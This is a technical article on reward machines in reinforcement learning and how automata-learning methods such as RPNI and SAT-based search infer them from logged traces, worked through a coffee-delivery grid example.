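# Inferring reward machines from agent interaction by automata learning

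## What a reward machine is and what it means to infer one

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that determines a reinforcement-learning agent's reward based on the events that have happened so far. Inferring one means reconstructing it from evidence when no one has written it down or its author cannot or will not share it. The evidence may be a log of past rewards, the outcomes of experiments, or only the behavior of a trained agent. Automata theorists have studied how to reconstruct finite-state machines since the 1950s, and research on reward machines borrows many of their methods.

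### Rewards that depend on history

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set S of states, a set A of actions and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1.

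In the textbook setting, the reward is also Markovian, meaning that it is a function r(s, a, s′) of the latest step. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example on a grid of 12 by 9 cells, where the agent earns 1 for fetching coffee and then reaching the office. An agent that starts in cell (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back and walks down two cells reaches the office in (4,4) and earns 1. An agent that skips the coffee and walks straight down makes the same last move, from (4,5) to (4,4), but earns 0. No function of the last step can produce both rewards, so the reward is history-dependent, or non-Markovian.

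A programmer could repair this case by adding "is carrying coffee" to the state of the environment. A reward machine is a general way of making such repairs. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that somebody has to program the reward function, yet the agent usually receives it as a black box. Writing the function as a small automaton exposes its structure, which a learning algorithm can use to learn faster. In 2018 a person still had to supply the machine. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) called that unrealistic in many practical situations in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, and had the agent infer the machine while it learned the task.

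### The formal definition

Take a finite set E of high-level events, such as "picked up coffee". A label is the set of events detected at one step, possibly the empty set, so the possible labels are the subsets of E, written 2^E. The labelling function L turns a raw step of the environment into its label L(s, a, s′). A reward machine over these labels has five parts:

- U, a finite set of states;
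- u0, the initial state, a member of U;
- 2^E, the set of labels it can read;
- δ, the transition function, which gives the next state δ(u, ℓ) after label ℓ in state u;
- σ, the output function, which gives the reward σ(u, ℓ), a real number.

The machine starts in state u0. At each step it reads one label, outputs a reward and moves to the next state. A trace consists of an episode's label sequence and the rewards received.

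Published definitions differ in where they attach the reward. In the 2018 paper, the reward depends on the machine states before and after the step. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) attach a reward function r(s, a, s′) to each machine state, and reserve the name "simple reward machine" for machines that output one number per state and label. The five-part definition above describes this simple kind, which Xu and colleagues also use. In automata theory, it is a Mealy machine with numerical outputs.

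A reward machine has finitely many states, which limits the rewards it can express. One state is enough for any Markovian reward, provided the labels carry the information the reward depends on. With more states, the reward can also depend on history, as long as finitely many regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can distinguish the histories that must be rewarded differently. Such rewards can involve loops, conditions and safety constraints, but not unbounded counting. For example, a machine can reward every third coffee, which takes three states, but no reward machine can give a reward exactly when the number of pick-ups so far equals the number of deliveries.

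### The coffee task

A version of the 2018 coffee task is small enough to work through by hand. It has three events: c (the agent picks up coffee), o (it reaches the office) and d (it steps on a decoration and breaks it). At most one event happens per step. On a step without an event, the machine stays in its current state and outputs 0, so label sequences can omit such steps. Each cell of the table gives the next state and the reward.

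| State | c | o | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (start, no coffee yet) | u1, 0 | u0, 0 | u2, 0 |
| u1 (carrying coffee) | u1, 0 | u2, 1 | u2, 0 |
| u2 (nothing left to earn) | u2, 0 | u2, 0 | u2, 0 |

The sequence o, c, c, o earns 0, 0, 0, 1 because visiting the office before getting coffee earns no reward and the second coffee changes nothing. The sequences c, d, o and d, c, o both earn 0, 0, 0. A second delivery earns no reward, so c, o, c, o earns 0, 1, 0, 0.

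### The product of environment and machine

The reward in this task depends on history, but only through the machine's current state. Pairing every environment state s with every machine state u therefore gives a larger model in which the reward is Markovian again. This model is the product. Its states are the pairs (s, u), its actions are those of the environment, and its transition probabilities are

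p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment still moves at random, and the label determines which state the machine moves to from u. The reward for the step is σ(u, L(s, a, s′)), which doesn't depend on anything before the current pair.

On the 12-by-9 grid, the product has 108 × 3 = 324 states. The move from (4,5) down into the office, which sometimes gave a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, is now several distinct transitions. From ((4,5), u0) it leads to ((4,4), u0) with reward 0, and from ((4,5), u1) it leads to ((4,4), u2) with reward 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that any policy has the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original task, so standard algorithms work without changes as long as the agent keeps track of u. The agent needs u because the best move in cell (4,6) is left before the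 coffee and down after it, and a policy that depends only on the cell cannot do both.

### When two histories are the same state

The machine's three states can be explained by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1957 result about finite automata whose idea carries over to machines that output rewards. Two histories count as the same state if and only if every continuation earns the same rewards after one as after the other. This rule sorts histories into groups, and the minimal machine has one state for each group. If there are infinitely many groups, no finite machine exists.

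In the coffee task, consider the empty history, the history c and the history d. The continuation o separates c from the other two, because it earns 1 after c and 0 after the others. No single event separates the empty history from d, since every event earns 0 after both. The continuation c, o separates them, because it earns 0, 1 after the empty history and 0, 0 after d. The reward machine therefore has at least three states. To infer the difference between d and the empty history from a log, the log has to include a run in which the agent breaks a decoration, then fetches coffee and takes it to the office.

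The agent delivered the coffee in the history "c, o" and failed in the history "d", but every continuation earns 0 after both, so by the rule they lead to the same state. That is why u2 in the table has no name like "done" or "failed". The reward on the step into u2 can still differ, since delivery earns 1 and breakage earns 0, and someone reading the log will see the 1. But calling that reward "success" is an interpretation that the rewards alone do not supply. A machine inferred from rewards therefore need not distinguish the two outcomes. An agent maximising reward need not distinguish them either, since Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent machine states have the same optimal action values.

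The machine drawn in the 2018 paper has separate states for delivery and breakage, although both loop forever with reward 0. Its format makes the reward depend only on the states before and after a step, so two steps from u1 with different rewards must end in different states. If the reward is attached to the label instead, as in the table, the two states merge. Parac and colleagues have a better reason for keeping success and failure apart. Their machines have an accepting and a rejecting state, and besides the reward, their learner receives signals for whether the episode is over and whether the agent reached the goal. An auditor who wants a machine that distinguishes "delivered" from "failed" needs extra signals of this kind in the data.

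A second kind of ambiguity comes from the environment. The two papers by Toro Icarte and colleagues define slightly different machines for the coffee task. The 2018 machine gives the reward on arrival at the office whatever else is true at that step, while the 2020 machine gives it only if the agent does not break a decoration in the same step. Interaction with their grid cannot distinguish the two machines, because no cell is both the office and a decoration. A label sequence is attainable if the environment can produce it with non-zero probability, and the two machines differ only on unattainable sequences.

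Xu and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment where a simulated car had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules. In a typical run, the final inferred machine differed from the true one but was equivalent to it on all attainable label sequences. Rewards cannot establish more than this equivalence. Even the reward machine for the coffee task would need only two states if the episode ended at the first delivery or breakage, because nothing could follow either event.

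### Three things an inference can start from

In passive inference, the learner receives a fixed set of logged traces, which record the labels that occurred and the rewards that followed. It must find a machine, usually the smallest, that reproduces these traces, and it cannot request more. The result therefore depends on which traces the log contains. For example, if the log contains only the trace c, o with rewards 0, 1, the smallest fitting machine has one state and gives reward 1 for every visit to the office (o). Ruling out this machine requires another trace, such as o with reward 0.

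In active inference, the learner has access to the running environment and chooses which label sequences to test, rather than waiting for them to appear in a trace. For example, to find which rewards the sequence d, c, o earns, it steers an agent through those events and records the rewards. The distinction between active and passive inference is not strict. In the method of Xu and colleagues, the agent keeps exploring and stores every episode whose rewards contradict the current hypothesis, but the learner builds the new machine passively from the stored traces.

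Inference is hardest when the learner sees the agent's behaviour but not its rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) assumes that the learner observes no rewards, labels or machine states. The learner is given a model of the environment, an upper bound on the number of machine states, and the agent's policy as a function of the environment states visited so far. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. For example, if an agent turns left in cell (4,6) before fetching coffee but walks down from that cell afterwards, the learner can infer that fetching coffee changes the machine state. The converse does not hold, because an agent can act the same way in different machine states.

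It is also compatible with quite different rewards. Shehab and colleagues call two machines (each with its labelling function) policy-equivalent if their optimal policies look the same to an observer who sees only the environment's states and the agent's actions. An old result on reward shaping, which Toro Icarte and colleagues apply to reward machines in their 2020 paper, shows how this can happen. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 0.5 in u1 and 0 in u0 and u2, the altered coffee machine gives a reward of 0.45 for picking up coffee, −0.05 for every further step spent carrying it, 0.5 for delivering it and −0.5 for breaking a decoration on the way. An observer could detect the change from the reward at the first pick-up, but never from the behaviour of an optimal agent.

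### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor, meaning anyone who examines an agent and its reward from outside, may want to know what the agent is rewarded for. That depends on the function that produces the rewards, and logged traces and experiments provide direct evidence about this function. For the coffee task, the table describes the function completely.

A reward machine may not match what its designer intended. In the table, an agent that delivers the coffee and then tramples every decoration in the building receives no penalty, because d in u2 has a reward of 0. The designer may have assumed the episode would be over by then, or may have forgotten this case. A perfect reconstruction of the machine would reproduce this omission without explaining it. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that reward machines in general do not solve this problem, and cited the view of Dylan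 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a hand-designed reward function is only evidence of what its designer wanted. The auditor also needs other evidence, such as design documents or the designer's own answers.

The auditor may also ask what the agent pursues. The evidence for this is the agent's behaviour. The reward it trained on can mislead, because training does not always produce the policy that maximises the reward. For example, one training method in the 2020 paper splits the coffee task into fetching and delivering and learns each part as a separate skill. The agent then heads for the nearest coffee machine even where a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. An observer who assumed the agent was optimal might infer that it prefers that particular machine, although the reward machine contains no such preference.

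## Choosing the events and the data: what inference assumes

Before running a learning algorithm, the practitioner has to choose which events the labelling function detects and which episodes go into the log. Both choices rest on assumptions about the task and the environment. If an assumption is false, the algorithm usually still returns a machine, so the practitioner has to look for the failure in the data.

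### Events that determine the reward

A reward machine reads only labels, so it must give the same rewards to any two episodes with the same label sequence. The labelling function therefore has to preserve every distinction that the reward depends on. Parac and colleagues also require the labels to determine whether the episode is over.

Suppose the coffee task has no detector for broken decorations, which leaves only the events c and o. An agent that fetches coffee and delivers it produces the events c, o and earns the rewards 0, 1. An agent that fetches coffee, tramples a decoration and then reaches the office also produces c, o, but earns 0, 0. No reward machine over these two events fits both episodes. The practitioner can find such conflicts by sorting the log by label sequence and looking for identical sequences with different rewards. Long episodes rarely repeat exactly, so it's better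 to compare their beginnings. For example, c, o, c and c, o, o both begin with c, o, so their first two rewards must agree.

A detector that is always wrong in the same place can cause the same problem. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, describe an office of ten cells in two rows, where the agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office without touching an obstacle. Among other errors, their faulty detector reports a second office in the cell directly above the real one. They conclude that no reward machine over these labels can encode the reward. This follows if an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, as on the coffee grid. From the false office, an agent with coffee can then earn 1 by stepping down into the real one or 0 by bumping into the wall above, and the detector reports "office" in both cases.

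A clash can also stay hidden because the two episodes differ in something irrelevant, such as an extra visit to the coffee machine. The learner can then fit both episodes by adding states that track the irrelevant difference. If the hypothesis gains states with every new batch of episodes, an event may be missing. The remedy is to compare the raw steps of the suspicious episodes and add an event that separates them, which is d in the coffee example.

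### The price of more events

Recording more events makes the table that the learner has to fill in much larger. The table for the coffee task has nine cells, because there are three states and at most one of three events occurs per step. With n yes-or-no events that can occur together, there are 2^n possible labels, so ten events give 1,024. A three-state machine then has 3,072 cells, and the learner has to guess every cell for which it has no data.

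More labels can also mean more experiments. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) cites a bound on the number of queries a learner needs when it chooses its own label sequences. The number grows at most in proportion to k² + kmn², where k is the number of labels, n the number of machine states and m the length of the longest counterexample. With three states and counterexamples of up to ten steps, this expression is 279 for three labels and 1,140,736 for 1,024.

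Usually only a few of the possible labels occur. The office grid of Parac and colleagues has eight events and so 256 possible labels, but only nine occur, including the empty one, if no two marked places share a cell. Rens and colleagues allow only one observation per step, so ten events give eleven labels, but their machines can't combine two events into one condition. Parac and colleagues allow such combinations and write each transition as a logical formula. The formula "coffee, and neither office nor decoration" fixes three events and ignores the others, so with ten events it covers 2^7 = 128 labels.

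At the other extreme, every cell of the grid can have its own event. These events are enough if the reward depends only on which cells the agent visited and in what order. Shehab and colleagues, whose method also learns the labelling function, use this fact to show that they never need more labels than the environment has states. With one event per cell, the coffee grid would have 108 labels, and the learner would have to discover separately that each coffee machine dispenses coffee. The result would be useless in a building with a different floor plan.

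### Steps that a log leaves out

Researchers often shorten traces before learning from them. Parac and colleagues delete the empty labels and then collapse each run of identical labels into one.

Deleting empty labels is safe if the machine stays in its state and outputs a known reward whenever nothing happens. Rens and colleagues include this assumption in their definition, where a "null" observation never changes the machine state and always gives the same default reward. The assumption would be false if the coffee went cold after ten steps, because the reward for the shortened trace c, o would then be 1 in fast episodes and 0 in slow ones.

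Repeated labels can be collapsed only if duration doesn't matter to the task. Shehab and colleagues require that if δ(u, ℓ) = v, then δ(v, ℓ) = v, so a second copy of the same label doesn't change the machine's state. The reward for the repeat must also be known, such as 0. The coffee table meets both conditions, but a machine that rewards every third coffee does not, and neither does the 2019 driving task of Xu and colleagues. On an ordinary road, their car has to stop at an intersection for exactly one time unit, so a second "stopped" label there is a traffic violation. Collapsing the two labels would delete the evidence for it. When clashes appear in the shortened log but not in the original, the shortening caused them.

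### Why "finite-state" assumes almost nothing

A reward machine must have a finite number of states, but this excludes almost nothing for tasks with a maximum episode length. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove that for these tasks, if the reward is any function of the label history that takes finitely many values, some reward machine reproduces it exactly.

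The machine in their proof memorises rewards, with a separate state for each time step of each possible trajectory that outputs the reward earned at that step. As printed, the construction has a small flaw, because two trajectories that begin with the same label may need different next states, and a deterministic machine allows only one. Using one state per label history fixes this, since the reward depends only on the labels. The result is a tree in which each state has one branch for each label until the episode ends. No two histories share a state, so the rewards after them can differ freely.

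For coffee episodes with up to ten events, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^9 = 29,524 states, whereas the table has three. The tree would reproduce the coffee rewards perfectly, but it would reproduce rewards set by coin tosses equally well, as long as the same history always got the same toss. So the fact that some finite machine fits the log is no evidence that the reward has any structure, and a tree built from a log can't be used to predict rewards for histories outside that log.

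The condition that the reward takes finitely many values is also mild. The same paper shows that a machine can approximate any bounded reward to any precision by rounding it to evenly spaced values. It also notes that a finite environment with episodes of limited length can produce only finitely many reward values.

Inference depends on the assumption that a small machine exists. Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1. A table with three states and three events has nine cells, and each cell has 3 × 2 = 6 possible combinations of next state and reward, which makes 6^9, or about ten million, different tables. A few dozen well-chosen rewards may be enough to identify the right one. With an arbitrary reward function, the learner would have to try all 3 + 9 + … + 3^10 = 88,572 histories of one to ten events, because each can earn 0 or 1 independently of the others. The learner can draw conclusions about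 histories it hasn't seen only because it assumes the machine is small. Xu and colleagues (2019) compare the preference for the smallest machine to Occam's razor and call it crucial for their proof that the agent eventually finds the best policy.

Some tasks that require counting have no small reward machine. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step after which it has visited the coffee machine and the office equally often. No reward machine can represent this reward for episodes of unlimited length. If episodes have at most 100 events, the theorem guarantees a machine, and the smallest one has 101 states, one for each difference between the two counts from −50 to 50. (A larger difference can't return to zero before the episode ends.) Episodes of up to ten events require 11 states, and episodes of up to 1,000 require 1,001. A machine inferred from 100-event episodes will therefore make mistakes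 on longer ones. The reward machine for the coffee task, by contrast, needs three states however long the episodes are.

A practitioner can check for this by learning first from short episodes and then from longer ones. If the number of states grows with episode length, the machine is probably approximating a counter. Adding an event such as "the two counts are equal" would solve the problem here, and the machine would need only one state.

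Many methods limit the number of states in the reward machine. Parac and colleagues allow ten. Shehab and colleagues also need an upper bound, and when the evidence is the agent's policy, they use it to calculate how long the observed histories must be. This length is the number of environment states times the square of the bound, so the coffee grid, with 108 states and a bound of three, requires 108 × 3² = 972 steps. They prove that any candidate consistent with all histories up to this length is consistent with all longer ones.

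### Repeatable rewards and a known start

Most methods assume that repeating an episode exactly also repeats its rewards. Xu and colleagues acknowledge making this assumption in the 2020 paper. If the reward is partly random, the log contains one label sequence with two different reward sequences, just as it does when an event is missing. The raw steps help to tell these cases apart. If an event is missing, the conflicting episodes took different paths through the environment. If the reward is random, episodes can conflict even when the agent visited the same cells and took the same actions, although hidden state in the environment can have the same effect. Adding events won't remove randomness, so a learner facing random rewards needs a statistical criterion instead of an exact fit.

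Every episode must also begin with the machine in its initial state. Rens and colleagues call being able to reset the agent and its environment an important assumption, and concede that a reset isn't always feasible. Their model treats the reset as an extra action with its own cost, which is available everywhere and always returns both the environment and the machine to their starting states.

The coffee task would be nearly impossible to infer without resets. After a delivery or a breakage, the machine stays in u2 and every later reward is 0. An uninterrupted run of a million steps would contain at most one reward of 1, and the experimenter could never try a different order of events. Resets also let the agent retry a failed attempt. In an environment with random movements, an agent that tries to produce a given label sequence succeeds only with some probability α. Rens and colleagues reset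 it as soon as a wrong event occurs and let it try again. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − α)^n, which is about 97% for α = 0.3 and n = 10.

An incomplete reset is harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose a technician returns a delivery robot to its starting cell but leaves the coffee on its tray. An episode that begins with o then earns 1 if the previous episode ended with the robot carrying coffee, and 0 otherwise. The problem can show up as a correlation between an episode's first rewards and how the previous episode ended. If the whole machine state carries over, the practitioner can join consecutive episodes into one long trace. Otherwise, the practitioner needs to add an event such as "starts with coffee" to the first label.

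### Sequences that the environment cannot produce

As the two published coffee machines showed, data from one environment can't distinguish machines that differ only on unattainable label sequences, because these sequences never occur there. In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues count a sequence of any length as attainable if every transition that produces it has a positive probability. The 2020 paper also requires the sequence to fit into an episode.

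The 2019 paper proves that its method eventually learns a machine that is correct on all attainable sequences, provided that episodes last at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For the coffee grid, where |M| = 108 and |A| = 3, the bound is 2^111 − 1, or about 2.6 × 10^33 steps. The office experiments in the same paper used episodes of 1,000 steps and still reached the optimal policy. The bound is a sufficient condition, so shorter episodes may well be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a log of ordinary length.

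Disagreement on unattainable sequences does no harm while the environment stays the same. Parac and colleagues give an example where it could matter later. In a variant of the coffee task, the agent can reach the office only after passing through the coffee location. Every label sequence that contains o therefore has a c before it, so the smallest machine rewards o and ignores c. It predicts every reward in that building correctly. If somebody opened a second door to the office, an agent that went straight in without passing the coffee location would earn 0, but the machine would predict 1. An agent trained with this machine in the altered building would learn to skip the coffee.

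The data from the original building don't reveal this problem. Parac and colleagues cite a possible remedy, a 2024 method by Hosein Hasanbeig and colleagues. The method looks for traces, up to a chosen length, that the hypothesis accepts but the environment can't produce. It adds these as negative examples and repeats the learning until it finds no more. In the building with one door, "office without coffee" would become a negative example, and the new machine would require coffee.

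But this is the right answer only because the designer wanted coffee. If the designer had wanted the agent only to reach the office, the building with one door would have produced the same successes, and the method would have added the same negative example. The floor plan determines which sequences are impossible, but not what reward they would earn if they became possible. To find that out, one has to read the reward code, ask the designer or run the agent in an altered building.

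The learner in the 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues also has a default for sequences the agent can't produce. To check whether a proposed trace of labels and rewards is correct, the agent tries to produce it. If it hasn't succeeded within a set number of episodes (500 in their experiments), the learner records the answer as "no" and corrects it if the trace turns up later. An unattainable trace never turns up, so its "no" stays in the data alongside real observations. Anyone who relies on the resulting machine should ask for a list of these default answers.

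### Branches missing from the log

An attainable sequence can also be missing from the log. A well-trained coffee agent fetches coffee, takes it to the office and never steps on a decoration. Its log may contain the trace c, o with rewards 0, 1 thousands of times, but no evidence about d. Even an auditor who knew the c and o columns of the table would have to guess the d column. That column has three cells, each with three possible next states and two possible rewards, so there are 6³ = 216 ways to fill it, all consistent with the log. In one, breaking a decoration ends the task; in another, it has no effect; in a third, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every decoration it breaks.

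A learning program may fill in such cells anyway. The faster of the two learners in the 2019 paper by Xu and colleagues sends every missing transition to a sink state with an arbitrary fixed reward. In the finished table, these cells look the same as those based on data. The practitioner should therefore run the log through the hypothesis and count how many times each cell is used, because an entry with a count of zero is a guess.

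Parac and colleagues warned in 2026 that when a policy exploits a known machine, the traces it collects are biased toward near-optimal paths. The log may then contain successes along a single route and lack the failures and unfinished episodes that a learner needs to identify intermediate states and alternative routes.

An untrained agent produces the opposite bias. In the coffee experiments of Parac and colleagues, an agent that moved at random broke decorations more often than it delivered coffee, and without a correction the first machine captured only the rule against breaking them. They corrected for this by giving successes, failures and unfinished episodes equal total weight. They also generated extra traces from the previous machine to preserve earlier findings when the corresponding episodes became rare. These traces made learning substantially faster on a task of touching four coloured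 balls in order with 80% reliable detectors. But they only repeat what the previous machine encodes, so they can't supply evidence about d if the agent has never broken a decoration.

Random exploration can supply it in theory. Xu and colleagues prove in the 2019 paper that an agent which sometimes acts at random will eventually follow every attainable trajectory, but this can take a very long time. If the agent picks a random action 10% of the time and has four actions, it takes any particular unwanted action with probability 0.025. To reach a decoration three steps off its route, it must do this three times in a row, which happens about once in 64,000 attempts. It would then have to fetch and deliver coffee, and receive no reward, to show that breaking a decoration changes the machine state.

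Staged episodes need much less data. If the c and o columns are already certain and the machine has three states, the label sequences (d, c, o), (c, d, c, o) and (c, o, d, c, o) determine the whole d column. In each sequence, the agent breaks a decoration in a different machine state and then attempts a delivery, which shows whether deliveries still earn any reward. If nobody can stage such episodes, logs from early in training, when the agent still made mistakes, are probably the best substitute.

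### Signs of failure and remedies

| Assumption | Sign of failure in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The events determine the reward | Episodes with the same labels but different raw paths earn different rewards | Add an event that separates the paths |
| Empty and repeated labels don't matter | Clashes appear only after the traces are shortened | Keep the full traces |
| A small machine exists | The number of states grows with the log or with episode length | Look for a missing event, or add one that does the counting |
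| Rewards are deterministic | Episodes with the same states and actions earn different rewards | Check for hidden state; use a method for noisy rewards |
| Every episode starts afresh | First rewards depend on how the previous episode ended | Reset fully, join the episodes, or record what carried over |
| The environment will stay the same | None in the original environment | List the impossible sequences; read the reward code or test in an altered environment |
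| The log covers the important branches | Some cells of the inferred table have a count of zero | Stage the missing episodes, or add logs from early training |

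## Learning a machine from recorded traces

Passive inference builds a reward machine that reproduces a fixed log of traces. One fast method is to build a large machine that stores the whole log and then shrink it. Another is to search for the smallest machine that fits the log, which can take very long. With either method, a short log can lead to a machine that fits every recorded trace but is still wrong.

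### Building the prefix tree

Suppose the coffee log contains the traces co/01, oco/001 and coco/0100. The last of these means that the events c, o, c, o earned the rewards 0, 1, 0, 0. The agent delivers coffee once in each of the first two traces and twice in the last, where the second delivery earns nothing.

The learner first arranges the traces in a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of a trace. Here the prefixes are ε (nothing has happened yet), c, o, co, oc, coc, oco and coco. Seven transitions connect these eight states, each labeled with an event and the reward it earned. The trace co/01 adds no branch because coco/0100 begins with it.

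The tree reproduces the log exactly but predicts nothing else. For example, it has no transition for a second c directly after the first. Building the tree still reveals any clash of the kind described in the previous section, because a clash would require one transition to have two different rewards.

### Merging states

The learner merges states of the tree. *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) recommends thinking of merging as generalisation, because a merged machine also covers sequences that nobody has observed. José Oncina and Pedro García published the standard algorithm, regular positive and negative inference (RPNI), in 1992 for automata that accept or reject sequences. RPNI treats two states as the same unless that would conflict with the log. Xu and colleagues adapted it to reward machines in their 2019 paper.

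Merging two states often forces other merges. If both have a transition for the same event, the merged state would have two next states for that event, which a reward machine can't have. The learner merges those next states as well and continues down the tree. If any of these merges would combine two transitions that have the same event but different rewards, the learner undoes all of them, including the first.

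The order in which RPNI tries merges matters. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains the procedure by colouring states. Red states are those RPNI keeps, and blue states are their direct successors. At the start, only ε is red. RPNI tries to merge a blue state with a red one, and if the blue state cannot be merged with any red state, it becomes red. This does not determine which pair to try first. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) sorts the pairs by length and then alphabetically, so c comes before o, and o before co. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), which applies RPNI to Mealy machines, also works from the root of the tree to its leaves, because the algorithm's convergence depends on this order.

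On the three coffee traces, RPNI attempts five merges:

| Attempt | What follows from it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| c with ε | o would earn both 1 and 0 | Undone, c turns red |
| o with ε | oc merges with c, and oco with co; all rewards agree | Kept |
| co with ε | coc would merge with c, but o earns 0 after coc and 1 after c | Undone |
| co with c | The two states have no event in common, so nothing can clash | Kept |
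| coc with ε | o earns 0 in both, and coco merges with ε | Kept |

Two states remain. State A combines ε, o, coc and coco, and state B combines c, oc, co and oco.

| State | c | o |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B, 0 | A, 0 |
| B | A, 0 | B, 1 |

This machine reproduces all three traces, but it is wrong. It gives a reward of 1 for every office visit while the agent holds coffee, even after a delivery, and a second c makes the agent lose the coffee.

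The first mistake was to merge co with c. The log only contains rewards for o after c, and for c after co, so no reward could contradict or support the merge. By contrast, two pairs of rewards agreed when RPNI merged o with ε. A variant called evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) counts such agreements as support and prefers the merges with the most. *Example-Free Learning* reports that many consider EDSM the best passive learner for accept-or-reject automata. On the coffee log it would return the same wrong machine, because by the time it reaches co, the merge with c is the only one consistent with the log. But the count is still a useful warning, so a practitioner should list all merges with zero support.

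The prefix tree remains useful after merging. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) applies RPNI to traces from cyber-physical systems and checks its results against the tree. This separates the results that the original traces support from those that only merging produced.

### Traces that rule out the wrong merges

The two-state machine's errors show up on two short traces. For coo, it predicts the rewards 0, 1, 1, but the coffee task gives 0, 1, 0. Once coo/010 is in the log, RPNI can no longer merge co with c, because o earns 0 after co and 1 after c. For cco, the machine predicts 0, 0, 0, but the task gives 0, 0, 1. The trace cco/001 shows that a second pick-up doesn't return the agent to the start state, because o earns 1 after cc and 0 after ε.

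With these five traces, RPNI returns a machine with three states, and the c and o columns are correct for u0 and u1. After a delivery, however, one more event of either kind wrongly resets the task. RPNI merges coc with ε because the log shows only that o earns 0 after coc, as it does at the start. It merges coo with ε because the log contains nothing after coo. The resulting machine therefore predicts a second reward of 1 at the end of cocco and of cooco. Adding cocco/01000 to the log blocks the first merge, and adding cooco/01000 blocks the second.

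RPNI now returns the c and o columns of the coffee table exactly, and it needs only four of the traces to do so: oco/001, cco/001, cocco/01000 and cooco/01000. These four traces form a characteristic sample. A log is a characteristic sample of a machine for a given learning algorithm if the algorithm returns an equivalent machine from that log, and still does when any other correct traces are added. Adding correct traces over c and o can't make the result wrong here, because they never contradict a correct merge and the four traces still block the wrong ones.

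Learning the d column requires separate traces, which the staged sequences from the previous section provide: dco/000, cdco/0000 and codco/01000. Together with the other four traces, they form a characteristic sample for the whole coffee table, with 28 events in total. RPNI can infer the wrong machine even from a log of a million episodes if the log lacks one of these seven traces.

*Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) proves a general result of this kind for MooreMI, a related merging algorithm for machines that attach outputs to states. Given a characteristic sample of the target machine, MooreMI returns an equivalent machine. The result can't show whether a particular log is sufficient, however, because checking that the log contains a characteristic sample requires knowing the target machine.

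### Finding the smallest machine

RPNI never reconsiders a merge it has kept, so it can end up with more states than necessary. *An Automaton Learning Approach* notes that its automata are often small in practice, but a proof that relies on minimal machines requires a guarantee that they are minimal.

Finding the smallest machine that fits a given log is computationally hard. Xu and colleagues point out that even deciding whether some machine with at most k states fits the log is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed machine quickly by running the traces through it. It is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, which follows from a result that E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 for accept-or-reject automata. No known polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

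The difficulty comes from gaps in the log. Assigning the states of the prefix tree to k machine states is like colouring a map with k colours, where two tree states need different colours if the same continuation earns different rewards from each. A tree state with few recorded continuations could take several colours, and each choice restricts the choices further down the tree. The learner may have to try a vast number of combinations before it finds one that works or rules them all out. If the log contained every label sequence up to a sufficient length, the learner could decide each merge by comparing continuations, without guessing.

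Xu and colleagues propose giving the problem to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, print such a formula in full. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the coffee events, it has three kinds of variables:

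- D(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ takes the machine from state p to state q.
- R(p, ℓ, r) is true if label ℓ earns reward r in state p.
- X(w, q) is true if the machine is in state q after w, where w is a beginning of some trace.

Five conditions connect them:

1. For every state p and label ℓ, D(p, ℓ, q) is true for exactly one q.
2. For every state p and label ℓ, R(p, ℓ, r) is true for exactly one r.
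3. X(ε, q) is true for the initial state and false for all others.
4. If X(w, p) and D(p, ℓ, q) are true and wℓ is a beginning in the log, then X(wℓ, q) is true.
5. If X(w, p) is true and the log shows reward r for ℓ after w, then R(p, ℓ, r) is true.

The formula is satisfiable if and only if a machine with k states fits the log, and the values of D and R in a solution describe such a machine. The learner starts with k = 1 and raises k until the solver finds a solution, so the machine it finds always has the fewest possible states. Verginis and colleagues add that the method requires an upper bound on the number of states. If the log has no contradictions, the size of the prefix tree can serve as this bound, because filling the tree's empty cells makes it a complete machine.

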